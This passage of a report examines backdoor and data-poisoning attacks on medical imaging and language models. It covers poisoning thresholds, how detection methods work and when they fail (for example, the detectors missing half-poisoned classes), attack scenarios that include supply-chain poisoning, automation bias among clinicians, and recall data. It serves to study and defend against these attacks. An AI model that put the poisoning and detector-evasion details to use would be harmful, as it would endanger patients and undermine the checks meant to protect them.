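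Abtahi and colleagues base their claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset, on this language-model study. For image networks, they say that a network trained on 10,000 images and one trained on a million both need about 200 to 400 poisoned images. They cite the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the stamped-square attack. Its experiments used handwritten digits and American street signs, with far fewer than a million images. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, Abtahi and colleagues give a range of 200 to 400 and cite a 2018 paper, published about two years before vision transformers appeared.

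They also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) to show that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attack. The study supports that point, because success rates varied with no consistent trend when the poisoned share stayed at 1% and the size of the training set changed. But its other results suggest that a fixed number of poisoned images does not always work. The study tested two subtle backdoor attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and look almost normal. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small everyday photographs, the attacks succeeded 1% and 2.7% of the time when the network trained from scratch. With 250 poisoned images in a larger collection, neither attack succeeded at all.

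Tamang also put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10 and got an attack success rate of 91.7%. The main difference is probably that Tamang's images had an obvious bright square and false labels. Unlike Tamang, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the images during training, a common practice that they found weakens attacks.

A few hundred poisoned images can therefore be enough to plant a backdoor in an image network, and 47 were enough in Tamang's small set of chest X-rays. The same number can have almost no effect if the attacker has to keep the labels correct and the changes faint. It is not yet known whether the number needed stays the same as a medical image dataset grows. This is plausible, since clean images don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model has learned about it. Settling the question would require repeating Souly and colleagues' text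 experiment with images, keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones. Until then, makers would be wise to plan for an attacker with a few hundred images, but not to treat 100 to 500 as a measured threshold.

Language models can also learn false medical information without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with about 2,000 false articles on vaccines. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Checking the models' answers against a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Doctors have more chances to notice this kind of poisoning than a backdoor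 because it affects every user who asks about the subject, but benchmark scores did not reveal either one.

### Four ways to search

Two of the best-known detection methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, date from 2018. Both examine a model's activations, the numbers its inner layers produce before its final output. The model labels triggered images based on the trigger, so their activations may differ from those of images without the trigger that receive the same label.

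To look for spectral signatures, the examiner takes all the training images with one label, say "normal", runs them through the trained model and records the activations from one layer. The next step is to subtract the average, which leaves each image's deviation from a typical "normal" image. The examiner then finds the direction in which these deviations vary most. The score of image *i* is

*s*ᵢ = ((*a*ᵢ − *ā*) · *v*)²

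where *a*ᵢ is its list of activations, *ā* is the average and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. The images with the highest scores are the suspects. The maker can inspect or remove them and train the model again.

The method works best when poisoned images are a small minority of their class. Suppose they make up a share *e* of the images labelled "normal", and clean and poisoned images form two tight groups a distance *D* apart. The average then lies *eD* from the clean group and (1 − *e*)*D* from the poisoned one. If *e* is 4%, the poisoned images score 576 times as high as the clean ones. If *e* is 50%, the average is halfway between the groups and all the scores are equal.

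Activation clustering begins with the same activations. The examiner compresses each image's activations to about ten numbers, then uses a standard algorithm to divide the images of each class into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may be the poisoned one. The algorithm always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the examiner needs a rule for when to treat the smaller one as suspicious. Tamang flagged it only if it made up no more than 35% of the class.

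Both methods require the model's weights and the complete training data, including the poisoned images, so they can't be used by someone who has only the finished model, or by a maker who inherited the backdoor from a model pretrained on someone else's data. Nwadike and colleagues also cite earlier research in which slightly different triggers evaded both methods. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the images containing the trigger did not form a single cluster, apparently because the backdoor depended partly on the prompt, so a detector that looks only at image activations might miss that kind of backdoor.

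Trigger reconstruction, the trigger inversion mentioned earlier, needs the weights and some clean images but no training data. The examiner picks a possible answer *t*, such as "normal", and starts from a blank or random pattern. A computer then adjusts the pattern step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

(average error in reaching answer *t* on images with the pattern) + *λ* × (size of the pattern)

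The number *λ* sets how strongly the search is weighted toward small patterns. The examiner repeats the search for every possible answer and compares the sizes of the resulting patterns. If one is suspiciously small, the examiner adds it to new images to test whether it makes the model give the corresponding answer.

When a model has dozens of possible answers, an unusually small pattern stands out because the examiner can compare it with the patterns for all the other answers. Many diagnostic models have only two answers, so the examiner has just two patterns to compare and may need clean models to judge what size is normal.

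Pruning is an attempt to remove a backdoor without first finding it. The examiner runs clean images through the model and notes which units hardly respond. Some of these may serve only to recognise the trigger, so the examiner deletes the least responsive units one by one until accuracy on clean images starts to fall. The examiner then usually trains the model briefly on clean data to repair any damage. Pruning requires access to the weights, clean images and permission to change the model. An attacker can defeat it by building the backdoor into units that clean images also use. Even if pruning works, the examiner still does not know whether there was a backdoor, and the resulting model is different from the one the maker validated.

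### The same detectors on two datasets

Tamang tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, separately and combined into one score, with five training runs at each poisoning level. The medical data were PneumoniaMNIST, the set of tiny chest X-rays described earlier. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor worked on 98.9% of triggered films, and clustering found 99.6% of the poisoned films. The spectral score separated poisoned films from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.986, and the combined score's AUROC rounded to 1.000. Clustering raised no false alarms on a model trained on untouched films.

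The results on CIFAR-10 were very different. With 10% of the images poisoned, the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 77.9% without poisoning. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs. The spectral score had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than chance, and the combined score was no better.

Tamang attributes the clustering failure to the 35% rule. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 images, and the attack added 5,000 poisoned images to one of them. Half of that class was therefore poisoned, too large a share for the rule to flag. Nobody has checked whether the algorithm had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones before applying the rule.

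Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed. The calculation above points to a possible reason, which is that clean and poisoned images should score the same when poisoned images make up 50% of the class. The other CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.934 when poisoned images made up 9% of the class and 0.811 when they made up 33%. This argument is only arithmetical and would need testing on the activations themselves.

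In this case, the heavier attack was harder for the software to detect, but a person could have found it easily. If half the images in a class have the wrong label and a bright square in the corner, the chance of opening ten at random and seeing none of them is about one in a thousand. At 1% poisoning, the detectors found the attack, which a quick look would probably have missed. Anyone who has the training data can run the detectors and check a sample of images by eye with little effort.

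Clustering also raised false alarms, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 images in two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data. Tamang could not explain why. Requiring both detectors to agree can leave poisoned images undetected. In one run on the chest X-rays with 5% poisoning, clustering alone found every poisoned film with no false alarms, while the two detectors agreed on only 61.7% of them.

The detectors' good result on medical data comes from a test with tiny images, a small network and a trigger that was always a bright square in the same place. The study did not include faint triggers such as FIBA's, or an attacker who designed the poisoned data to avoid these detectors. It shows that the detectors can catch a crude attack on a small medical dataset, but it gives no detection rate for full-size scans.

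### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised search for backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 and began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results and uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor. Several teams built detectors, and separate evaluators tested them on models without telling the teams which ones had backdoors. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data. Hospitals are in the same position, although TrojAI covered AI in general, not medical devices specifically.

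One group of detectors analysed the model's weights for statistical anomalies, without running any images through the model. This method was fast and worked best on small models, when the examiners had a reference set of similar models. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor changes the weights too slightly to stand out. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

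Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Success at finding backdoors in image classifiers is therefore little evidence that a method would find them in software that drafts radiology reports.

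The programme also found that an attacker could exploit shortcuts a model had learned by accident, such as an association between cows and grass, in much the same way as a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". An examiner who reconstructs a small, effective trigger has therefore found a real weakness but has not shown that anyone planted it. The maker should fix it either way to protect patients, but an examiner investigating sabotage would also need records of who handled the data and the model.

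TrojAI turned to removing backdoors in 2022. The methods it tested can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be sure afterwards that the model is clean. Khan and colleagues' repairs were also only partial. If a maker discovers a backdoor and has trustworthy data, training a new model from a clean starting point is safer than trying to remove the backdoor, although the new model will need validating again.

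### Who could run each test

Hospitals lack the access that most of these methods require. A regulator could run more of them if makers supplied the weights and training data. The table shows what each party could do with its usual access, not what it does in practice.

| Test | What the examiner needs | Maker | Regulator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking through training images | Training data | Yes, except data behind a bought-in pretrained model | Only if the maker supplies the data | No |
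| Spectral signatures | Weights and full training data | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the maker supplies both | No |
| Activation clustering | Weights and full training data | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the maker supplies both | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights and some clean images | Yes | Only if the maker supplies the weights | Rarely, because the model file is often encrypted |
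| Weight analysis | Weights and a reference set of similar models | Yes, but building the set is costly | Only with the weights; could share one set across products | No |
| Pruning | Weights, clean images and the right to change the model | Yes, followed by new validation | Could ask the maker to do it | No |
| Repairing a prompt | The prompt, the foundation model and clean labelled images | Yes | Could ask the maker to do it | Only if it adapted the model itself |
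| Checking heat maps | A triggered image and a map of what influenced the answer | Yes, if it has a triggered image | Only with a triggered image and access to the maps | Only if the software shows maps and a triggered image turns up |

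## How a triggered error could reach a patient

Hospitals can't run most of these searches themselves, but their clinicians can overrule the software. How well this protects patients depends on what the software is used for and how clinicians react when it is wrong.

### What stands between the output and the patient

As a second reader, the software marks suspicious areas on an image that a radiologist also reads. If a trigger makes the software miss a tumour, the radiologist can still find it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. A more cautious arrangement adds the software to two human readers who don't see its results. In ScreenTrustCAD, a screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram with a high AI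 score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A backdoor that lowered the score would remove that extra chance of finding a cancer, but it would not affect the two human readings.

Triage software moves urgent cases up the worklist. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians, cites a trial at four stroke centres where software that spotted blocked brain arteries, combined with group messaging, led to clot removal starting about 11 minutes sooner. If a trigger made the software report such a scan as normal, the patient would lose that time, and the scan would wait its turn until a radiologist read it. The harm is a delay, which matters a great deal in a stroke and much less in a slow-growing disease.

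The software can also replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in many European screening programmes. If the remaining radiologist sees a cancer on a mammogram that the software marked as normal, the case usually goes to a third reader or a consensus meeting. If the radiologist misses the cancer too, the two readings agree and nobody reviews the mammogram again. Hospitals have good reasons to want this arrangement. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In a simulation with British screening data, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that replacing the second reader would cut reading time by 32%.

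Autonomous software issues the final report on films it judges normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. If a trigger makes it report an abnormal film as normal, that report goes straight to the referring doctor and no radiologist sees the film. The error is then caught only if the referring doctor suspects it, the hospital spot-checks the film, or symptoms bring the patient back. Sánchez describes a related system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial with 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% without a specialist checking its results at the point of care.

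### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The experiments on this bias used ordinary AI errors or errors that researchers invented, not backdoored models. They are still relevant, because a clinician sees the same wrong answer whatever caused it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't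 show how the radiologists would have done alone.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these cases when using the tool.

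False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that makers should focus on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. But the AI readings always came second, and both changes could also have occurred if readers had become less willing to recall women by then. The study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

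False alarms misled less experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%, while the rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

Clinicians can still do better overall with AI. In a study by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%. Agreement between the pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

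These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how well the pathologists resisted its errors. Closer agreement among pathologists also doesn't protect against a backdoor, because they will agree if they all follow the same wrong answer.

Wrong advice did less damage in two studies where clinicians gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, wrong AI guidance overturned a correct first judgement in 7% of consultations. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points after wrong feedback, and by 9.6 points among students. These results fit Pesapane's advice, but the studies differ in too many other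 ways to prove that the order of reading explains the smaller effect.

Training clinicians about AI may not be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with serious errors in three cases. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

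Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. A similar cross-check might expose a triggered error if the other models did not share the backdoor.

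Applying any of these figures to a backdoor involves some guesswork. Software without a backdoor tends to fail on difficult cases, whereas a trigger could make backdoored software miss a large, obvious tumour, which a radiologist would be more likely to catch. However, clinicians in these experiments saw wrong advice in a large share of cases and had some chance to become suspicious, while a rare trigger might appear only after years of good results.

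### When the software decides how many people look

The Swedish MASAI trial shows how AI can reduce the number of human readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a score of 10, and only one read each of the others, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. About 90% of mammograms had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

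Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the mammogram-reading workload fell by 44%. This is strong evidence that the workflow is good for ordinary patients, but the trial did not test how it would perform if the AI were sabotaged.

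In this workflow, a trigger that lowered the score would remove the second radiologist and leave the first without any marks. Taib and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the effect. If two unaided readers each miss 29% of difficult cancers and their errors are independent, together they miss about 8%, while a single reader whose software marks nothing misses 61%. The real gap is probably smaller, because two radiologists tend to find the same cancers difficult.

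Keeping two readers helps less if both see the same wrong AI output. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated five ways of using AI and found that automation bias made results worse with several readers but better with a single reader. The single-reader results presumably improved because the AI was usually right, which it would not be on films containing the trigger.

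### How many cancers would doctors miss?

A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

missed cases = diseased patients × share triggered × attack success rate × share the clinician fails to catch

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women. In MASAI's AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared between screenings, so about 800 of the women would have cancer. Assume an attack success rate of 95%, which is within the range of the laboratory results, and a radiologist who misses 61% of the cancers that the software does not flag, as in Taib and colleagues' study.

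In a targeted attack, someone adds the trigger to the mammograms of five women with cancer, which is 0.625% of the 800:

800 × 0.00625 × 0.95 × 0.61 = 2.9 missed cancers

In the second attack, the trigger is a common feature, such as a marking that one type of scanner adds to its images. If 20% of the women with cancer have it, then:

800 × 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.61 = 93 missed cancers

The result depends heavily on the last number:

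| Who reads the triggered film | Missed, five women targeted | Missed, common feature |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist who misses 20% | 1 | 30 |
| A radiologist who misses 61% | 3 | 93 |
| Nobody, because the software reports alone | 5 | 152 |

Some of these cancers would have been missed even without the backdoor, and not every extra missed cancer would lead to a death. Screening with software without a backdoor missed 19.5% of cancers in MASAI, so about 30 of the 152 women in the common-feature attack would have had a missed cancer anyway. The backdoor then adds about 63 missed cancers with the 61% figure and almost none with the 20% figure.

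The attack that harms more women is also easier to notice. Ordinary testing should expose a feature that makes the software miss a fifth of all cancers, so this version assumes that the feature was absent from the test data, perhaps because the hospital bought the scanner later. The 63 extra misses would reduce the number of cancers found from 640 to about 577. Chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by about 25, so a programme that monitored its figures closely might notice the drop. The three cancers missed in a targeted attack would not stand out from the 155 or so that the programme misses anyway.

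### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi and colleagues imagine attacks on eight kinds of healthcare AI, including some that schedule operations or allocate organs rather than diagnose. Several of these attacks would cause a general bias and need no rare trigger.

| Target | How the attacker gets in | Effect | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider adds films to an archive used for retraining | Misses pneumonia in certain groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
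| Clinical language model | Insider gives biased feedback during training | Favours certain drugs | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider enters fake feedback | Favours certain providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained across hospitals | One compromised hospital sends poisoned updates | Misclassifies rare cancers | Over a year | Medium |
| AI note-taker | 200–500 recruits pose as patients with scripted histories | Distorts models later trained on the records | Over a year, or never | Low |
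| Organ allocation | Insider alters past records | Favours certain centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage | Insider alters records of past emergencies | Gives certain groups lower priority | Over a year | Low |
| Medical foundation model | Attacker poisons training at the supplier | Affects 50–200 institutions | Over a year | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues say their detection times are expert judgement, not measurements. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a range of 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems in general. They rate none of the eight scenarios "high" confidence, a label they reserve for claims that healthcare studies directly support.

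The attack on a pneumonia detector described earlier requires 250 to 300 poisoned films, a product that learns from the hospital's own films, and an insider who can get false labels past whoever checks them. Many authorised products are not retrained on a hospital's own films. The attack also targets a whole demographic group, so comparing the model's sensitivity across groups after each update could reveal the problem in much less than a year.

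The supply-chain scenario begins at a company that makes a foundation model for medical images. A foreign state, a competitor or a rogue employee adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples to the model's training data. Hospitals buy the model and adapt it to their own patients, but the backdoor survives. Each hospital sees only a few odd errors, and the supplier has legal and commercial reasons to deny that anything is wrong. Even if investigators find the backdoor, they may not be able to tell who planted it.

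Abtahi and colleagues compare this to the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders inserted malicious code into a software company's updates and reached thousands of organisations. The comparison supports the claim that skilled attackers can get inside a trusted supplier, but it provides little evidence about whether a backdoor would still work after dozens of hospitals had adapted the model in different ways. Laboratory evidence on that question is mixed.

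### Why anyone would do it

Abtahi and colleagues list five goals an attacker might have: harming particular patients, sabotaging an institution, damaging a competitor, attacking a group for ideological reasons, and personal or financial gain. They suggest that an insurer might want software that makes patients seem less ill, and a drug company might want software that favours its products. A clinic paid for each procedure could profit from false positives. Such fraud would need many wrong results to be worthwhile, and those results would leave a pattern in billing records and follow-up tests.

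An attacker who wants to harm one particular patient must plant the backdoor in advance, know where the patient will be scanned, get the trigger onto the scan and hope that no clinician notices the disease. Anyone able to alter that scan in the hospital's archive could often erase a tumour from it or change the written report without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful if the attacker can add the trigger without entering the hospital's systems, for example with an object that the patient wears during the scan.

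A backdoor seems better suited to sabotage by a state or an extremist group. It could sit unnoticed in many hospitals until a crisis, or worsen care for one group of patients while looking like ordinary bias. These attackers may value secrecy more than money and be willing to wait.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are much easier to carry out than backdoor attacks. Criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand payment to restore them. They need no access to a model's training, can use the same methods against almost any organisation, and learn within days whether the attack has worked. Ransomware can also harm far more patients at once by shutting down scanners, laboratories and records. It is the better choice for an attacker who wants money or immediate disruption, and a hospital with a limited security budget should deal with it first.

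The objection is weaker for attackers who want to stay hidden, since victims of ransomware know they have been attacked. Some defences help against both ransomware and backdoors, such as limiting who can change files on the server that runs the model. But protection against ransomware would not stop a backdoor that arrived inside a properly signed product from a trusted maker. Extortion would be easier, because it needs no working backdoor. A criminal could claim to have planted one and demand payment to reveal the trigger, and the hospital would have no reliable way to show that the claim was false.

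## What recalls, incident reports and monitoring show

As of December 5, 2026, none of the official notices, recall studies or incident reports described here identifies a backdoor in the model of an authorised diagnostic device.

However, attackers have broken into the kind of system researchers use to build such models. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that hackers used AI agents in September 2026 to enter a university server running MONAI Label, open-source software for labelling scans and training imaging models. The agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them write files to the server without logging in, and later gained full control of it. Amazon's threat intelligence team, which uncovered the attack, linked it to China with moderate confidence but did not establish that a government was responsible. MONAI Label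 is not an authorised diagnostic device, and the article does not report changes to labels or models, but an intruder with full control of the server could have changed the labels on training scans.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no device has a backdoor, because hospitals can rarely inspect a model, a dormant backdoor causes no errors, and a triggered error looks like an ordinary missed finding. As an invented example, suppose someone estimates a 10% chance that at least one authorised device has a backdoor, and a 5% chance that such a backdoor would have been discovered by now. The lack of a confirmed case should lower the 10% estimate only to about 9.5%. If the chance of discovery were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 1.1%. In neither case does the lack of a confirmed backdoor justify raising the estimate.

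### The Contec patient monitor

In January 2025, US agencies reported a backdoor in the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese company's bedside monitor that displays heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and other vital signs. The backdoor was in conventional software, not in a machine-learning model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its findings in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025).

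CISA's team was checking Contec's fix for a vulnerability that an outside researcher had reported. The team examined three versions of the monitor's built-in software and found the same internet address written into all of them. Public records showed that the address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. One function could fetch files from that address and overwrite the monitor's own files, which would let whoever controlled the address take over the device. CISA thought it very unlikely that this was a normal update feature, because the function did not check that the files were genuine, track their versions or record which files it had replaced.

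The monitor also tried to send patient data to the same address. When the team connected a monitor to a simulated network and entered a fake patient, it began transmitting as soon as it had started up. The team saw attempts to reach the real address but no exchange with it. Contec sent CISA two corrected versions in late 2024. The second left the network connection off at start-up but still contained the suspect function, which could switch the connection back on.

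The FDA issued its own warning on January 30, the same day as CISA, in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). It told hospitals to stop using any of these monitors that relied on remote monitoring. They could keep using the others at the bedside after unplugging the network cable and turning off any wireless connection. It also told staff to watch for displayed vital signs that did not match the patient's condition. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the flaws, and there was no patch at the time.

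Researchers at the security company Claroty disputed the agencies' interpretation in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* They bought a monitor, read the software from its memory chip and concluded that the suspected backdoor was most likely a badly insecure design. Their main evidence was that manuals from Contec and its resellers printed the address and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. If a hospital did so, the monitors would send their data to that computer. But Contec had chosen a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks, so a monitor on a network set up differently would try to reach someone else's computer on the internet. The researchers could start the update only by pressing a button while the monitor was booting, and they found no server offering files at the address.

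Claroty still considered the flaw dangerous. At a 2022 conference, its researchers had used it to take over a monitor, and their demonstration included fake vital signs.

CISA revised its advisory on February 25, in *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*. The revision added a description of a second hidden function, which Claroty had reported, and explained that the first ran when someone tried to update the monitor from its menu. CISA still listed the first function as a backdoor. It advised hospitals to take the monitors off their networks or, if they could not, to block the addresses. It knew of no public exploitation.

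In July 2025, Contec released a patch that removed networking from the monitors, so they could be used only at the bedside. This dealt with the danger but did not settle the dispute about intent. Both sides could read the code and agreed on most of what it did. The argument for an innocent explanation rested largely on the manuals. A backdoored model would be harder to investigate, because investigators could not read its purpose from its weights.

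### Security recalls of imaging software

Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* that a security flaw led to the recall of IntelePACS, a system from Intelerad Medical Systems that hospitals use to store and view scans. Attackers could hijack an administrator's session, then change or delete study data and lock out legitimate users. The FDA put the recall in Class II, the middle of its three classes, which covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Intelerad told hospitals to enforce strict access controls while it developed patches, but they did not have to stop imaging. Yesil mentions no attack that had used the flaw.

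Someone who took over an administrator's session could also add a trigger to a film before a diagnostic model analyzed it. The planned patches would fix the flaw that allows this takeover, but they would not show whether any connected model had a backdoor.

A similar recall concerned GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays mammograms and other images. Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, reports that a flaw could expose users' login details on hospital workstations. These cases show that the recall system can deal with a security flaw once someone has identified it.

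An earlier IntelePACS recall, listed in the FDA's database as *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025), involved an accidental fault that behaved much like a backdoor. For some PET/CT scans, the software miscalculated the standard uptake value, which measures how strongly tissue absorbs a radioactive tracer and helps doctors assess cancer. According to the California Department of Public Health (CDPH), this happened only with scans made on the days when the clocks changed for daylight saving time, and it could have led to an incorrect diagnosis. Tests on scans from any other day would not have revealed the fault, and in the United States the clocks change on only two Sundays a year, when many PET departments see few patients.

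### What the recall studies count

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices on the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Makers attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delays or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. The study's only other category was changes made after authorisation. It had no category for security or tampering, so a recall caused by a backdoor would probably have counted as a diagnostic error.

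About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices with a 510(k) clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also associates missing information on clinical performance studies with a higher risk of recall. Better trials might therefore prevent some ordinary failures, but they would do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

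Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if makers had labelled them as recalls. A maker that discovered a backdoor and replaced the model in a routine update would not appear in their figures.

Many recalls have little to do with the AI model. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and reports 113 recalls involving 40 devices. Of those recalls, 85 were for software problems. Some products flipped images or displayed a different patient's scan. Two scanners had lubricating grease that could leave marks on images of the head. One product had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. A backdoor could also cause low sensitivity, but so could many ordinary faults, and a short recall entry is unlikely to show which was responsible.

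### What adverse-event reports leave out

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of reports, but its table gives only 82% for the four largest product codes. The code used for radiology triage software has just two reports. Lin and colleagues found at least one report for only 36 of the 691 devices they studied.

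A low number of reports does not show that a product is safe. Babic and colleagues point out that a careful maker may report more problems than a careless one, and that the database does not show how often each device is used. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it and report nothing. Other countries may provide even less information. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, raises the concern that many adverse events stay hidden and that details are often not public.

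The reports that do exist have large gaps:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Two of these gaps would make a backdoor harder to investigate. Without a date, an investigator may not be able to tell which version of the model was in use, and without a location, it is hard to tell whether the errors came from a single hospital.

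Each report is classed as a malfunction, an injury or a death, with no separate type for deliberate tampering. Reports also include a written account and more detailed codes, but a reporter could use these to record sabotage only if they already knew of it or suspected it. Otherwise, a missed diagnosis triggered by a backdoor would be recorded as an ordinary malfunction or injury, if anyone reported it at all.

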